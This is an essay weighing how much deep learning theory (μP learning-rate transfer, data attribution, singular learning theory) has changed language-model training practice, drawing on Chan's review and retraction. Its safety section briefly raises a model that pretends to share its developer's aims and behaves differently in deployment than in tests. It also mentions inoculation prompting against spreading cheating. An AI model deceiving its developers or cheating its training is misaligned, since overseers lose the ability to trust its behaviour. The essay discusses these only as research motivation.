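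Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The obvious method is to retrain the model without each example in turn, which would take a million training runs for a million examples. The neural tangent kernel measures how much training on one example changes the prediction for another. If the network is nearly linear in its weights, researchers can use the kernel to estimate each example's contribution from the gradients of a trained model, without retraining it. It's hard to see how anyone would have reached this method by trial and error. But Simon and colleagues don't name a developer that changed its training data because of it.

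That leaves learning-rate transfer as the main case, and it is also the one that skeptics take most seriously.

### A skeptical review and a partial retraction

In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who previously worked at METR, wrote that the theory has mostly produced more theory, deriving patterns that people already knew. Chan accepted μP as a notable exception but thought people could have found it by experiment or derived it from simple toy models. Deep learning engineers had also told Chan that academic theories of this kind weren't useful in practice for language models.

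The engineers' reports deserve some weight, but Chan doesn't say how many there were or where they worked. Several developers have documented their use of μP, so the reports can't be true of the whole industry. Engineers may also use a theory without noticing, because it is built into a software library or a configuration file they inherited. Recht pointed out in 2017 that practitioners adjust their networks until the usual optimizers can train them. A better optimizer may then do worse on those networks, so a new idea can look useless partly because existing systems were adjusted to suit older methods.

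Chan's two alternatives to the theory, experiments and toy models, have different implications. If experiments alone would have led to μP, no explanation was needed. But a toy model is itself an explanation, since it derives the rule from assumptions about a simplified network. The short argument that Adam's updates to a hidden unit add up in proportion to the layer's width is one such explanation. If that argument was enough, only the advanced mathematics was unnecessary. Simple derivations are also much easier to find once somebody knows the answer.

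A few days later, Chan partly retracted the review in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had attributed μP to the genius of one person, Greg Yang, and had seen no coherent tradition behind it, but reconsidered after rereading older papers. Researchers at Google Brain had already worked out how signals pass through a very wide network with random weights. The inputs to each layer's units follow a normal distribution, so one can calculate their variances and correlations from those in the previous layer. Yang had collaborated with some of these researchers and generalized their approach. Chan concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice.

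This is a reason to think better of the theory as a science, but it doesn't add any applications. Chan still describes μP as the main, or only, concrete application, and still considers a theory of why networks generalize far from established. But if several people were developing the same ideas, μP probably depended less on Yang than Chan had thought, and more on a community of theorists.

### What would show that an explanation was needed

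The easiest evidence to check is whether practitioners used a rule before anyone explained it. If they did, they didn't need the explanation to find it. The linear scaling rule for batch sizes was already in use when theory "clarified" it, as Simon and colleagues put it. But an explanation can still help to extend a rule, and similar analysis later supported the square-root rule that Ai2 adopted.

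The timing of μP suggests that developers would not have found it as early without the theory. Learning rates had been expensive to tune for years, so developers had good reason to look for rules that transfer from small models to large ones. Yet nobody seems to have published μP's separate rules for each part of the network before Yang and Hu derived them. This is only moderate evidence, because a company could have had such rules and kept them private.

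Chan is probably right that experiments alone could have led to something about as useful as μP. μP has six settings, a learning rate and a starting weight size for each of three parts of the network. An engineer could change one setting at a time, and trying four new values for each would take 24 extra runs, which is practical with small models. Trying five values of each in every combination would take 15,625 runs at a single width, which nobody would do. Kalra and Barkeshli found that most of the benefit came from not lowering the embedding learning rate in wider models, so one well-chosen sweep might have been enough. With the theory, people knew which settings to look at, which might have taken much longer to work out by trial and error.

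How much search a theory saves depends on what developers would have done without it. Suppose a team wants to try ten learning rates. It could tune the full model directly, use μP and tune one model 160 times smaller, or fit a rule to models 160, 80 and 40 times smaller. The table gives the computation for each option as a share of one full training run.

| Method | Small models see as much text as the full model | Text shrinks in proportion to model size |
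|---|---|---|
| Tune the full model | 1,000% | 1,000% |
| μP with one small model | 6% | 0.04% |
| Fit a rule to three small models | 44% | 0.8% |

Compared with tuning the full model, μP saves almost ten full training runs. The fitted rule saves nearly as much, because most of the saving comes from experimenting on small models. The theory's contribution is the difference between the last two rows, about 38 percent of a run in one case and under 1 percent in the other. The second column also overstates μP's benefit, since the original theory doesn't cover how to adjust the learning rate for longer training. But a fitted rule can fail when a team extrapolates it to a model 40 times larger, and one failed run could use more compute than all the sweeps. Simon and colleagues don't estimate how much tuning μP has actually saved.

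The best evidence would be a controlled comparison in which teams with equal budgets set up the same model with and without the theory. Zhou and colleagues came closest to this. Their fitted rule did better than μP, though their μP recipe may have been at a disadvantage. NVIDIA and the K2-Horizon team also trained large models without μP, so developers can manage without it, but we can't tell from these examples how much time or computation it would have saved them.

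### A theory of data

One commenter on *Quick Paper Review* drew a different lesson from theory's small influence. Theorists now have sophisticated accounts of how networks learn, but these still explain little about the leading language models. The commenter took this as evidence that the important complexity is in the data. In physics, almost any collection of particles can behave like a gas, but whether a piece of metal will crack depends on the details of that piece. A language model's abilities may similarly depend on the details of its data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to measure this using only the three tasks' loss functions.

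Chan replied that theory was already sophisticated in 2016, and that the random-label experiments of that year showed that a theory of generalization must account for what the network is trained to learn. Data alone can't explain learning either, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. And if theories of learning haven't been useful, Chan saw no particular reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful. Simon and colleagues think that both are necessary.

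*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) argues for studying data because the same architecture trained on different datasets produces completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar internal representations. This is a good reason to care about data, but developers already choose it by experiment, as Meta did when it tested data mixtures on small models. A theory would change their practice only if it could predict which data will help, and do so with less compute or more reliably than those tests.

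### The safety argument

Rahimi wanted more understanding partly for safety. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he wrote, as quoted by Live Science, but he wanted systems that affect health care and public debate to be built on reliable knowledge. Simon and colleagues add that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate. A theory that connected training to abilities might have given regulators something better to measure than the amount of computation.

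Hoogland compares AI to early steam engines. In 1817, a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich killed ten people. A British parliamentary committee investigated and recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. Thermodynamics came decades later. Hoogland tells this story in support of theory, but it also shows how much practical rules could improve safety before the theory existed.

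The stronger part of Hoogland's argument is that tests may not be enough for AI. A boiler behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but two models that behave identically in training and testing can differ once people use them, for instance if one is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Telling them apart would require some understanding of what each has learned internally.

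Hoogland hopes to get this from singular learning theory, which treats learning as a competition between regions of possible weights. With n training examples, the theory favors the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region. The number λ is small when many different weights in the region do almost equally well, which makes the solution simple in this theory's sense. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and a more complicated one has λ = 10 but a loss lower by 0.01. The simple one is preferred until there are about 4,200 examples, and the more complicated one is preferred after that. If the two solutions behaved alike in tests but not elsewhere, a developer would want to know that the switch had happened.

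The theory describes an idealized form of Bayesian learning, not the gradient descent that developers use. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and proposes checking the theory's predictions in real networks. Commenters on Chan's retraction disagreed about how serious the gap is. No developer seems to have based a published safety decision on the theory.

μP, the theory that has influenced training most, has little to do with safety. One commenter on the retraction described it as just a way of keeping the size of a network's activations stable, and couldn't see it leading to any deep understanding relevant to safety. Chan agreed that μP by itself isn't relevant, and cited it only as evidence that theory can produce something useful. In the original review, Chan had objected that this kind of theory doesn't try to identify the algorithms a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to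 audit one.

Chan thinks much simpler theory has done more to change practice. Toy models of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and Chan reports that at least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production. Anthropic's inoculation prompting also came from an informal explanation of how cheating spreads, not from a mathematical theory of training. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behavior to psychology, which is the closest match for the explanation behind inoculation prompting.
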